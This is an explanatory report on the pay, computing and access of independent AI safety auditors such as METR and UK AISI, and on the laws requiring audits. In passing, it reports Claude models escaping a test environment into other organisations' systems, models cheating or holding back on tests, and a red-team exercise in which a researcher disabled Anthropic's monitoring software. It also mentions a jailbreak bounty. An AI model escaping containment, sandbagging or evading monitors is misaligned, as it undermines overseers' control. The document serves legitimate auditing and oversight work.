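# Pay and Computing Access for Independent AI Safety Auditors

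## Who audits AI models from outside, and what the work takes

An AI safety auditor is an outside person or organisation that tests a company's AI models or reviews the company's claims about their safety. A developer is a company that trains and releases models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the largest. Developers also test their own models and usually publish some of the results in a system card, a document released with the model. But a developer with a product to release has a reason to interpret its own results favourably, and much of the evidence readers would need to check them is confidential. Outside auditors are meant to provide an independent check. Who pays them, who supplies their computing and what they are allowed to see all affect how far others can rely on their findings.

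Auditors' basic tool is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well safeguards restrain it. One evaluation might ask a model to break into a practice server. Another might give the model a coding task it can cheat on and count how often it does. Models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and developers charge by the token. An auditor usually reaches a model through the developer's application programming interface (API), an online connection that lets software send requests and receive replies. API credits are prepaid or free use of the API, so a developer that gives out credits is supplying computing without paying anyone a fee.

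Auditors can have different degrees of access to a model. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access also lets them examine the model's internal workings, such as its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its activations (the values the model computes for a particular input). Between these two levels, a developer may share the model's written reasoning or internal documents. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed practice at the end of 2025 and found that most outside evaluators had only black-box access, often the same access as any customer.

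### The kinds of auditor

METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. Donors fund it, and it takes no money from AI companies, though it uses free tokens from them. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Apollo Research does related work, focusing on whether models deceive the people who use and oversee them, but it is a research company and charges fees.

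Governments have their own testers, the best known being the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Brundage and colleagues credit their tests with uncovering safety problems that developers then fixed before release. But they doubt that governments can do most of the auditing, because public bodies struggle to hire and keep enough specialists and to keep up with the industry. They would rather have private auditors do the work under public supervision. Several of these researchers work for private auditors, including METR and Apollo, so they have a stake in this recommendation, but the staffing problem is real.

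Some outside auditors are assurance and consulting firms that already check other companies' security or accounts. Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm, sells accredited AI assurance services. Its chief executive, Desai (2026), has asked in *Schellman CEO* who audits the AI auditors. Accenture has also entered the field, through a partnership with Anthropic.

### Testing a model and auditing a company

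METR described its early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude as informal pilots or research collaborations, and asked people not to regard either model as audited, for three reasons. METR did all of the work under a non-disclosure agreement, so it had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody had formally agreed that the findings would bear on the decision to release. METR also had too little access for a proper evaluation. OpenAI gave it several early versions of GPT-4, but not the final one, and did not let it train the model further.

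Brundage and colleagues give a demanding definition of a frontier AI audit, which combines verification and evaluation. Verification means confirming that a specific claim is true, such as how much computing went into training a model. Evaluation means measuring or analysing the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. With deep and secure access to non-public information, the auditor verifies the developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. "Frontier" covers general-purpose models no more than a year behind the best. The audit covers the whole company, including the models it uses only internally, its protection against theft and the way it makes safety decisions. A model could do well on every test while its developer guarded the weights badly, and an auditor who looked only at the model would miss this.

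They also grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels, according to how much the auditor takes on trust. Level 1 is the best of current practice. At level 2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more non-public information and rely less on the company's word. At level 4 an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first level 1 audits, so METR has moved some way towards the role it once disclaimed.

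People commonly use "audit" for both testing a model and examining the company behind it, though most outside work is still model testing. A model test needs a budget for engineers and a great many tokens. A company audit also means paying people who can interview staff, read governance records and judge whether a security control works.

### From agreement to published report

No standard procedure exists, but a typical engagement runs roughly as follows.

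An audit starts with a contract in which the auditor and the developer settle which version of the model the auditor will see, with what access and for how long, and what the auditor may publish. Brundage and colleagues found that these contracts are usually bespoke and confidential, and that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, want the auditor to write down the question, the system version, the methods and the evidence it needs before testing begins, and to record and justify every later change. That would make it harder for either side to narrow the question once results come in. This stage takes the time of senior staff and lawyers.

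Next, the developer gives the auditor access, and the auditor builds new tests or adapts old ones. The specialists' hours start to add up at this stage. A test of help with biological weapons needs a biologist to write the questions, and a hacking test needs security engineers to build a network worth attacking. Someone also has to write the scoring code, confirm that the tasks are solvable, and check that the answers were not in the model's training data. Tests also go out of date. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, describes AI systems that are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them, and a task that no model could do last year may be useless for testing this year's models.

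The next step is elicitation, which means getting the model to show its full ability through better prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. Without it, a low score may only mean that the auditor used the model badly. The GPT-4 pilot tested earlier versions of the model. OpenAI's system card, which METR quotes, acknowledged that the released version had improvements relevant to those versions' limits, such as a longer context length. It concluded that reliably judging the launched model's risky abilities would require testers to test the final version and do further training themselves. Elicitation takes both scarce engineers' time and a lot of computing, since each idea for a better prompt or tool has to be tried.

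Computing is the main requirement for the full runs. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, the model gets ten attempts at each, and each attempt takes a million tokens. A full run then uses a billion tokens, and the auditor needs another billion for each new version of the model.

People then read the logs. An attempt may have failed because the model lacked the skill, a tool broke, the model refused, or it recognised the test and held back. Software, including other AI models, can sort the logs and flag the odd ones, but someone who knows the task well still has to decide what a strange transcript means. This is the stage that suffers when time is short, and Kalkar and colleagues cite reports of developers demanding "razor-thin" turnaround times.

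The auditor now sends a draft to the developer, which checks the facts and asks for redactions. Both can be reasonable, because an auditor may have misunderstood how a safeguard works, and publishing exactly how to defeat it would help attackers. But the review also gives the developer a chance to soften or remove findings that merely embarrass it. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions, and would send the unredacted report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. Kalkar and colleagues add that unresolved disputes should stay visible in the record, and that "insufficient evidence" should be a valid result, so that a company gains nothing by withholding what the auditor asked for. Answering the developer's comments takes more expert time but almost no computing.

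The published result may be a full report by the auditor or a paragraph in the developer's system card, and some cards do not name the auditor. The findings gradually become outdated because developers keep changing their models, often without letting auditors examine them again. Kalkar and colleagues propose that each finding apply only to the version and conditions of use that the auditor examined.

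### Why demand has risen

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. The article also reports that Meta and OpenAI disclosed similar incidents that year. In a Quinnipiac University poll that Kalkar and colleagues cite, 86 percent of Americans already favoured mandatory independent safety standards for developers, even if AI development slowed as a result. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

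On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, though the White House's later statement lists SpaceX instead of xAI. According to Mascellino, the accord has four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external "auditor or evaluator" who assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that oversees all of it. The external assessment is closer to a company audit than to a model test because it covers the company's controls, but "auditor or evaluator" could include firms that do either kind of work.

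The accord creates no legal duty. The White House announced no means of enforcing it, and Trump called it "morally binding", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The deadlines were set on 3 December, after the companies met with the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the same day, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the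 December deadline for hiring an auditor with a signed contract and no audit under way. Even so, six of the world's richest technology companies had four weeks to hire from the same small pool of auditors.

State law goes further. Rules in California, New York and the European Union had mostly required developers to assess their own risks and disclose the results. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) identifies independent verification as the new element in Illinois. The table lists the measures that Kalkar and colleagues had found by October 2026.

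| Measure | Status | Effect on outside audits |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, July 2026 | Large frontier developers must have an independent audit every year from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Law, September 2026 | The state can designate independent verification organisations (IVOs); developers need not use one |
| California AB 1405 | Law, September 2026 | AI auditors must register with the state by 2029 |
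| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law, May 2026 | Pilot scheme with up to five approved IVOs; use is voluntary |
| Virginia HB 797 | Law, April 2026 | A state commission studies whether IVOs would be useful |
| Ohio HB 628 | Bill, December 2025 | Voluntary state licence for IVOs |
| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | Audits of frontier models twice a year by IVOs with a CAISI licence; overrides some state AI laws |
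| FRONTIER AI Act | Federal bill, July 2026 | Assessments of the largest developers every six months by IVOs with a Commerce Department licence |

An IVO is a body that a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems. So far, only Illinois has required developers to hire an outside auditor. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audit duty begins a year later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audit covers the developer's compliance, so model tests alone would not satisfy the requirement. The law applies to developers with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding year. The state's attorney general and its emergency management agency enforce it, and private citizens cannot sue under it, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.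 The official summary on LegiScan's *IL SB0315* also lists requirements for giving the auditor access and for reporting, retaining and publishing the results.

Illinois requires auditors to be competent and financially independent of the developers, but Kalkar and colleagues list no authority that would decide who qualifies. California's governor approved SB 813 on 9 September, according to the text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Under that law, the state's Government Operations Agency designates organisations that can show expertise, independence and documented methods, but developers do not have to use them. The federal proposals would both license auditors and require developers to be audited, twice as often as Illinois does. Their prospects are poor for now. Duball reports that Trump opposes federal legislation and that Congress is at an impasse.

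### People, computing and access

All of these schemes need the same three scarce inputs. One is qualified people. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool that overlaps heavily with developers' own staff and contractors, and warn that auditors with the same training and friends as the people they check may overlook the same things. A company audit also requires interviewers, security specialists and experts in the harm at issue, in addition to machine-learning engineers.

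Computing is easier to buy, but the bill grows with the number of attempts, the length of the tasks and the pace of new releases, and the seller is often the company being tested. Access is harder still to get. Whatever their budget, auditors can get the final version of an unreleased model, its weights or the minutes of a safety meeting only if the developer agrees or a law requires it. Kalkar and colleagues, borrowing a phrase from a 2026 work by Smith, McKenzie and Jones, write that an evaluation limited to what the developer chooses to show would be "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them".

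## What auditors and AI companies pay

Specialists who can test a frontier model can usually also get a job at a company that builds one, so auditors have to compete with developers on pay. An offer can include a fixed yearly base salary, a bonus (extra cash, often for good results or for signing the contract), and equity (part-ownership of the employer, usually as shares). The value of equity rises and falls with the company's. Auditors can come close to developers on base salary, but they cannot match the equity, which for most of Anthropic's staff is now worth far more than several years of salary.

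### Advertised salaries

METR puts pay ranges in its job adverts. The range in *Member of Technical Staff, Research* was $250,000 to $450,000 in March 2026. By June, METR (2026) had raised it to between $285,548 and $503,116 in its job feed and was open to paying exceptional researchers much more. A later advert, *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, has the same range for the engineers who run the tests and check the results.

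These figures are well above METR's earlier ones. Around 2024, METR offered research scientists $158,000 to $365,000 and research engineers $180,000 to $420,000. In 2025 its research scale still ran from $158,000 to $420,000. Since then, in roughly a year, the bottom of the scale has risen by about 80 percent and the top by about 20 percent. Some of the increase may reflect a change in hiring, since METR has merged several research posts into one advert and may now be looking for more senior people.

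Security specialists cost the most. METR's *Platform Engineer, Application Security* role pays $328,000 to $579,000 and requires at least seven years' experience. The engineer protects the systems on which METR runs AI agents, including early versions of unreleased models. The pay range in METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics* listing, from late August 2026, starts at $402,048. That role requires someone who has investigated serious break-ins from start to finish and can investigate break-ins by AI agents the same way. METR competes for these specialists with banks and cloud companies as well as AI companies.

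Government pay is much lower. UK AISI's *Research Engineer, AISI* offers £85,000 to £135,000, and senior technical staff can earn up to £145,000. At $1.30 to the pound, £135,000 is about $175,000, far less than the lowest salary on METR's current research scale. Engineers generally earn less in London than in the San Francisco Bay Area, which explains some of the gap. AISI staff also get a civil service pension, to which the employer contributes nearly 29 percent of base salary.

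Even these salaries required a way round the civil service pay scale. IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness* lists total pay of £65,000 to £75,000 for a junior grade at AISI, made up of a £35,720 base salary and a "technical talent allowance" that accounts for about half the total. UK AISI tells applicants that the allowance is an ordinary part of their pay, which they can spend as they like. In the US, CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. Federal law caps ordinary civil service salaries at a little under $200,000, and agencies can exceed the cap only through special exceptions.

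| Employer | Post | Yearly salary | Equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Research and evaluation staff | $285,548–$503,116 | None |
| METR | Cloud infrastructure engineer | $285,548–$428,581 | None |
| METR | Application security engineer | $328,000–$579,000 | None |
| METR | Cyberforensics specialist | $402,048–$578,583 | None |
| UK AISI | Research engineer | £85,000–£135,000 | None |
| UK AISI | Research scientist, junior grade | £65,000–£75,000 | None |
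| CAISI | Any post on ordinary federal pay | Under $200,000 | None |

METR's *Careers* page describes its salaries as "competitive with top AI labs". The Chinese financial site 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), which retells Business Insider's account of a visit to METR, reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, said pay is close to the AI companies' but doesn't include shares. METR has an interest in sounding generous, though candidates with rival offers could quickly find out if it were exaggerating. Its job adverts list many benefits, from catered meals to 21 weeks of parental leave, but no bonus.

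The comparison does not hold for a few star researchers. In *What OpenAI Researcher Salaries Tell Us About The AI Talent Battle*, Konrad (2025) reported in July that the best could command more than $10 million a year to change companies, about twenty times the top of METR's pay scale for researchers.

### Equity, and the listing that made it saleable

Developers usually grant equity in stages over about four years, a process called vesting, and an employee who leaves early loses whatever has not vested. Granting new shares costs the developer no cash, so a developer whose investors expect it to grow enormously can offer staff equity worth very large sums. The existing shareholders bear the cost, because each new share slightly reduces the fraction of the company they own.

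METR is a nonprofit, so it has no shares to give staff. Apollo Research is a company, so it could offer staff its own shares and charge clients more to cover higher salaries. But the value of an auditor's shares depends on profits from auditing, a far smaller business than selling AI models. Auditors also cannot sensibly give staff shares in the developers, because the staff would then profit from a favourable finding. An auditor that wanted to match developers' pay would have to make up the difference in cash.

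Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, which gave some idea of how much its employees' shares were worth. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) put the combined holdings of its roughly 5,300 employees at $232 billion, an average of nearly $44 million each. The average is misleading because early employees hold so much of the total. *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) reported that at least 400 early hires had $100 million or more.

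The news agency IANS's *Anthropic IPO creates over 5,000 of its employee millionaires* (2026) reports that about 5,100 employees, or 96 percent, had holdings worth more than $1 million. Nearly 2,800, just over half the workforce, had more than $10 million, and around 600 had more than $100 million. The median employee therefore had a little over $10 million, about a quarter of the average.

Many of these people were recent hires. Anthropic had fewer than 1,000 employees at the end of 2024, according to IANS. Even if all of them stayed and passed $10 million, about 1,800 people hired over the next two years must have too. An engineer who chose an auditor over Anthropic in early 2025 may have given up more than METR would pay in twenty years.

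These figures are estimates of paper wealth, which changes with the share price. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Listing Turns 5,300 Employees Into Paper Millionaires* (2026) reports that Anthropic sold shares at $83, and that they opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at $97.17. A holding worth $10 million at the close was worth about $11.5 million when trading opened.

The listing also made shares much easier to sell. Employees of a private company can usually sell only when the company arranges or permits a sale. Once the shares trade on an exchange, anyone can buy them, although most companies forbid insiders to sell for the first few months, a restriction called a lock-up. Before the listing, The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported that Anthropic was considering letting existing holders sell in the offering, combined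 with longer lock-ups than usual. According to IANS, employees other than the founders were able to sell a limited portion of their shares from the first day.

Anthropic's listing makes recruiting harder for auditors in one way and easier in another. A recruiter at METR could once point out that a developer's shares might never be worth anything, or might be impossible to sell for years. That argument is now much weaker against Anthropic, since a candidate can look up the share price. But employees who have already made their money can now afford to leave. Palazzolo raised that possibility in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* on the morning of the listing.

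### One candidate's choice over four years

Suppose an experienced evaluation engineer is choosing a job in December 2026. METR offers $400,000, near the middle of its range. A publicly traded developer offers the same salary, in line with METR's account of the market, plus shares worth $1 million at today's price that vest over four years. We assume the size of that grant, which is modest compared with the holdings at Anthropic. AISI offers £135,000, and CAISI offers the maximum that ordinary federal pay allows. The table shows total pay before tax, assuming no raises and that the engineer keeps all the shares until the end.

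| Offer | Salary over four years | Value of shares | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | About $0.7 million | None | About $0.7 million |
| CAISI | Under $0.8 million | None | Under $0.8 million |
| METR | $1.6 million | None | $1.6 million |
| Developer, share price halves | $1.6 million | $0.5 million | $2.1 million |
| Developer, share price unchanged | $1.6 million | $1 million | $2.6 million |
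| Developer, share price triples | $1.6 million | $3 million | $4.6 million |

The developer's offer is worth more than METR's even if its shares lose half their value. The salaries are equal and the shares come on top, so the employee takes less risk than someone who accepts a lower salary in exchange for equity. The two offers would be equal if the shares became worthless. If the share price stays where it is, METR would have to pay $650,000 a year to match the developer's total.

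A grant that grew to $10 million, about the median holding at Anthropic, would be much harder to match, because METR would need to add $2.5 million a year to one person's salary. But a candidate joining now can't count on a similar gain. Existing staff received many of their shares when the company was worth far less, and someone who joins after the listing gets shares at the market price.

The engineer would also earn about $900,000 less over four years at AISI, a government institute, than at METR. That is nearly as much as the $1 million pay gap between METR and the developer when the share price stays flat.

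### What salaries mean for an auditor's budget

On 14 August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months (METR, *Updates*). This was much more than its share of a large 2024 grant, which was about $17 million (METR, *New Support Through The Audacious Project*, 2024). Besides donations, METR has one small contract, for technical help to the European AI Office, according to AI Engineer's *METR* profile.

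With $71 million, METR could employ 40 technical staff at an average salary of $400,000 for about 3.4 years, if it spent the money on nothing else. Salaries would come to $16 million a year, and adding 30 percent for payroll taxes, benefits, offices and administration brings the total to $20.8 million. If the average salary were at the bottom of METR's current research scale, the money would last 4.8 years, and at the top it would last 2.7. If the $400,000 average rose by 14 percent every year, the money would last just under three years. The bottom of METR's scale rose by that much between March and June 2026.

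That is comfortable for METR at its present size (35 people in August), but it would not pay for the growth METR wants. Its founder, Beth Barnes, would ideally make the team many times larger, according to 金融界. At the same average, salaries for a team five times as large (175 people) would cost $91 million a year, and the $71 million would last about nine months. METR says in its advert for evaluation staff that it does not yet run evaluations with the scale, speed and reliability that a formal role in regulation would need.

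An auditor that charges fees can do the same calculation by the week. A specialist paid $400,000 a year costs $520,000 with overhead, or $10,000 a week, so five of them working for eight weeks would cost $400,000 before any computing. That is less than 0.1% of annual revenue for a developer large enough to fall under the Illinois audit law, whose threshold is $500 million in revenue. Developers can easily afford auditors' salaries, but it is difficult for them to fund an auditor without gaining influence over its findings.

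### Should auditors match developers' pay?

Barnes argued for doing so in an earlier fundraising appeal for METR. Part of METR's job is to judge developers' arguments that their models are safe. Barnes said these arguments increasingly depend on details of how a company trained a model and built its safeguards, and that most people who understand such details are people developers want to hire, so METR has to compete with developers directly. She added that "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies meant METR's recruitment was limited partly by how much money it could raise.

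Auditors have good reason to hire people who have trained large models, because a reviewer without that experience may not notice that a safety argument rests on a doubtful step. They have equally good reason to hire for security, because holding confidential information about unreleased models makes them worth attacking. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and, in a separate incident, had probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. *METR DFIR Role* (Ottenheimer, 2026) puts the loss from the stolen key at roughly $600,000 in model credits over three weeks, which is more than a year's salary at the top of METR's range for the engineer whose job is to prevent such incidents.

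It is less clear that raising salaries further would bring in many more people. By August 2026 Barnes had told Business Insider that METR could raise the money it needed but was short of talent. METR had by then raised its research salaries to as much as $503,116, and its staff had grown from about 20 in 2025 to 35. Higher pay may well have helped, but the posts remained hard to fill. Either candidates are holding out for equity, or too few people have the skills. Higher salaries would do little to solve either problem in the short run. Painter expects that clear regulation would persuade more AI company employees to join, even without shares.

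One objection to matching AI companies' pay is that donors could fund more auditors with the same money. The $16 million that pays 40 people $400,000 each would pay about 90 at UK AISI's top rate for research engineers. A team that large seems possible, because AISI pays less than half of what METR does and still built what it calls, in *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*, the largest and best-funded team in the world working to understand advanced AI risks. But AISI is in London, has a government's authority behind it, and struggles to keep specialists, as Brundage and colleagues argue public bodies generally do. A nonprofit in Berkeley that offered $175,000 would probably not get 90 people of the same quality.

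The pay auditors need to offer also depends on the job. AI developers are not bidding millions for the interviewers and governance specialists who work on a company audit. METR already pays different rates for different work, and in 2025 it offered a technical recruiter $150,000 to $200,000. Donors would spend much less if auditors matched developers' pay only for jobs where the two compete for staff, rather than for every job.

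Auditors do not match the whole of a developer's offer, even when they match the salary. The engineer in the example gives up $1 million to join METR at an equal salary, which is already a demanding test of commitment. Some people worry that a high salary also attracts people who would work for anyone, whereas accepting a low one shows that someone cares about safety. This would be a serious concern if auditors matched the whole offer, but as things stand, cutting the salary as well would mostly exclude people with children, debts or a Bay Area mortgage, however committed they were.

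High pay could also move auditors between organizations without increasing their number. An AISI researcher who joins METR can more than double their salary, while an OpenAI researcher who does so loses the equity. On pay alone, METR's offer therefore appeals more to people who already work in the public interest than to people at developers. METR's growth does not show whether this is happening, because headcount figures do not show where recruits came from. If many came from government, donors paid a lot for a small increase in the world's auditing capacity.

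Ottenheimer criticizes the salaries for a different reason. He mocks METR's range for the cyberforensics post and points out that METR investigated an incident at OpenAI on OpenAI's premises, used about $400,000 of credits that OpenAI had donated, and gave OpenAI the right to redact the report. He argues that paying investigators well does not make them independent. He is right, but lower salaries would not make them independent either, and might make auditors more eager to please a company that could later hire them.

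Public pay rules raise the hardest problem, because they prevent governments from keeping up if private auditors match developers' salaries. The UK's talent allowance roughly doubles a junior researcher's base salary, but the total is still far below METR's. The US federal pay cap is even more restrictive. Even if private auditors did most of the testing, governments would still need staff who could supervise them and recognise a poor audit, and those staff would have to accept less than half of what the auditors earn.

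## Recruiting and keeping specialists by means other than salary

Money alone has not filled METR's posts, so auditors also need other ways to recruit. Most of these cost far less than matching the shares developers offer their staff. But many of them reach people who already work for developers or know those who do, which could make auditors less independent of the companies they check.

### The skills an audit team needs

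The table lists the main skills that a company audit needs.

| Skill | What the auditor needs it for | Who else hires for it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning engineering | Elicitation, running the tests, judging claims about how a company trained a model | AI developers |
| Cybersecurity | Building hacking tests, investigating break-ins by AI agents | AI developers, banks, cloud companies |
| Information security | Protecting the auditor's own systems, checking how well a developer guards its weights | The same companies |
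| Biology | Writing and marking questions about dangerous pathogens | Universities, drug companies |
| Statistics | Deciding how many attempts a test needs and whether a difference in scores means anything | Drug companies, banks, universities |
| Interviewing | Questioning a developer's staff and comparing their answers with the records | Accounting, consulting and law firms |

Machine learning engineers who have worked on the largest models are probably the scarcest specialists. Few companies train such models, so most people with that experience work, or recently worked, for a company that needs auditing. Security specialists, who are METR's best-paid staff, are the next scarcest because break-ins by AI agents are so new that hardly anyone has investigated them for long. There are plenty of biologists, but an auditor needs one who knows dangerous pathogens well and can keep the test questions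 secret. Statisticians and interviewers are easier to find, though most would have to learn how AI models work.

Kalkar and colleagues cite a survey in which participants rated technical expertise as the most important condition for credible verification, but they think a team needs much more, including people who know the places where the system will be used. One of their examples is a proposal that teams testing AI tools for accessibility should include disabled people and run tests in homes and workplaces. A team of only engineers could miss faults that disabled users would quickly notice.

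### Work tests, trials and referrals

METR hires mainly by watching candidates work. Its hiring process can include a coding screen, take-home tests, interviews and an in-person trial of about two days. METR pays candidates for the tests and the trial, where visa rules allow, and covers their travel. Judging candidates by their work lets METR consider people without famous employers or degrees.

Trials are cheap compared with salaries. Suppose a finalist gets $1,000 a day for two days and $1,500 for travel. If a METR specialist who costs $10,000 a week spends both days with the candidate, that adds $4,000, and the trial costs $7,500. If one finalist in five gets the job, trials cost $37,500 per hire, less than a tenth of a $400,000 annual salary.

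The trial has become more important because AI has made take-home tests less informative. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that AI agents can complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, so an auditor may learn little about an applicant from a good take-home answer. But trials can exclude people whose contracts with a developer forbid outside work, or whose visas don't allow them to accept payment.

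Employers pay a referral bonus to an employee who recommends someone they then hire, usually after the new person has stayed for some months. A $10,000 bonus would be 2.5 percent of a $400,000 salary, whereas recruitment agencies commonly charge 20 percent or more. But people recommend their friends and former colleagues, and at an auditor many of those work for developers. A referral scheme would therefore bring in more people from the group that auditors most need to recruit outside of. It would also add little if the staff already know most of the qualified candidates.

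### Unreleased models and published findings

For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI agent, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. A developer's employee may know one company's systems far better, but is unlikely to get access to the internal models of all four. A researcher who wants to know how dangerous the best models are may accept losing a good deal of equity in exchange for this wider access.

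Auditors can also offer the chance to publish, which matters to academics because their careers depend on publishing. METR's recruits in the spring of 2026 included researchers from leading PhD programmes, and METR credits its hiring that spring to strong interest from candidates and support from donors.

Both attractions depend on the developers. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but a researcher who gave up shares to publish would still see much of their best work removed. An auditor that recruits by offering access also has one more reason to stay on good terms with the companies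 that grant it.

The chance to do interesting research doesn't help much in recruiting or keeping people for routine work, such as repeating last month's tests on this month's model and reading thousands of logs. If auditors hire mostly people who want to make discoveries, those people may leave once the job becomes repetitive, as it probably will when the law requires regular audits.

### Secondments and part-time contracts

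Under a secondment, a university or government department lends an employee for a fixed period, and the borrower usually pays some or all of the person's salary. In the US, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets federal agencies borrow university staff for up to two years at a time, and the National Science Foundation has long filled many of its scientific posts this way. The university can keep setting the salary, so CAISI could use a secondment to bring in someone who would not accept ordinary federal pay. With the same 30 percent overhead as before, a professor on $200,000 would cost $5,000 a week, half as much as a METR specialist on $400,000.

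Secondments often end just as the person has become good at the job. University researchers may also depend on developers for grants or free computing, and an official on loan to a private auditor may later have to supervise that auditor. Secondments suit governments better than private auditors because pay is a bigger problem for governments.

Part-time contracts suit experts whom the auditor needs only briefly. A virologist who spends 60 hours writing and marking questions at $200 an hour costs $12,000, while keeping a full-time specialist on the project for eight weeks would cost $80,000. Kalkar and colleagues would allow specialist subcontractors as long as one lead organisation remained accountable for the audit. A contract can also serve as a long trial for a full-time job. METR moved some of its strongest infrastructure contractors into full-time jobs in the spring of 2026.

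The arrangement works less well when a strange result turns up after the contract has ended. Developers also hire the same consultants. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) gives the example of Luke Hewitt, who consulted for OpenAI on AI persuasion risk and is listed as a contributor on its GPT-4o system card. Hewitt later co-wrote a report assessing GPT-4o for Transluce, an outside evaluator. An auditor that refused everyone with such a history might struggle to find any expert on AI persuasion.

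### Bounties

A bounty is a payment for a result, open to people the organiser has never met. In late 2024 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) offered bounties for tests of what AI agents could do on their own, such as copying themselves across the internet. Applicants first submitted a design, and those who reached the second stage received £2,000 for computing and had until 15 March 2025, at the latest, to build the test. AISI paid the full bounty only for work that met its criteria, and expected a successful test to earn £100 to £200 per hour of development, or £3,000 to £15,000 in total. It extended the first deadline because more people were interested than it had expected.

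Those rates are higher than AISI's own salaries, since £135,000 a year is roughly £70 an hour, but participants risked failing. If half of the finished tests had met the criteria, average pay would have been £50 to £100 an hour, with no pension or paid holiday.

Attracting entrants to a bounty is fairly cheap. In traditional bug bounties, companies pay hackers to report security flaws. Rethink Priorities' *AI Safety Bounties*, written in the first half of 2023, estimated that these drew about one participant for every $50 of prize money. The figure may not apply to AI evaluations, which take longer to build. Rethink Priorities put the cost of trying out an AI safety bounty at $50,000 to $500,000, plus one to six months of an organiser's time.

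Judging a contest's entries can cost more than its prizes. OpenAI's ChatGPT Feedback Contest in 2022 drew 1,500 entries for 20 prizes of $500 in API credits. One researcher told Rethink Priorities that none of the entries taught OpenAI's researchers anything valuable, and mainly blamed the way OpenAI had set up the contest. At 15 minutes per entry, reading them all would take one person more than nine weeks. Paying a specialist at METR's rates for that time would cost about $94,000, over nine times the value of the prizes.

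The most developed market is for finding ordinary security flaws. *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* (Longpre, 2025) reported that Google had paid outside bug finders $12 million in a year, but that there was little comparable reward for finding other flaws in AI systems. Some developers do pay people to defeat their safeguards. In July 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that would make its ChatGPT agent answer ten forbidden questions about biology and chemistry. That would pay for two and a half weeks of a METR specialist's time.

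Bounties are a poor substitute for an audit. A participant usually gets only the public version of a model and has no right to see the developer's records. If the developer runs the bounty, it can require participants to keep quiet about flaws they might otherwise publish. Bounties are better for finding talent. The 22 most successful hackers on HackerOne, a bug bounty platform, had each earned more than $1 million by 2022. An auditor could use the same kind of public record to find people its staff don't know.

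### Movement between developers and auditors

Developers are still the most direct source of people who understand frontier models. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 and announced a move to METR. Benton (2026) argued in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that politicians would not restrain AI development while the public could not see what was happening inside the companies, and that someone had to show that independent checks were possible. Benton had also led a 2024 paper on testing whether models could sabotage their users' work, and AISI recommended that paper to its bounty applicants as guidance. A recruit like Benton knows how a developer builds its safety arguments and which internal records an auditor should ask for. That knowledge goes out of date as developers change their methods, so auditors need new recruits from developers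 every year.

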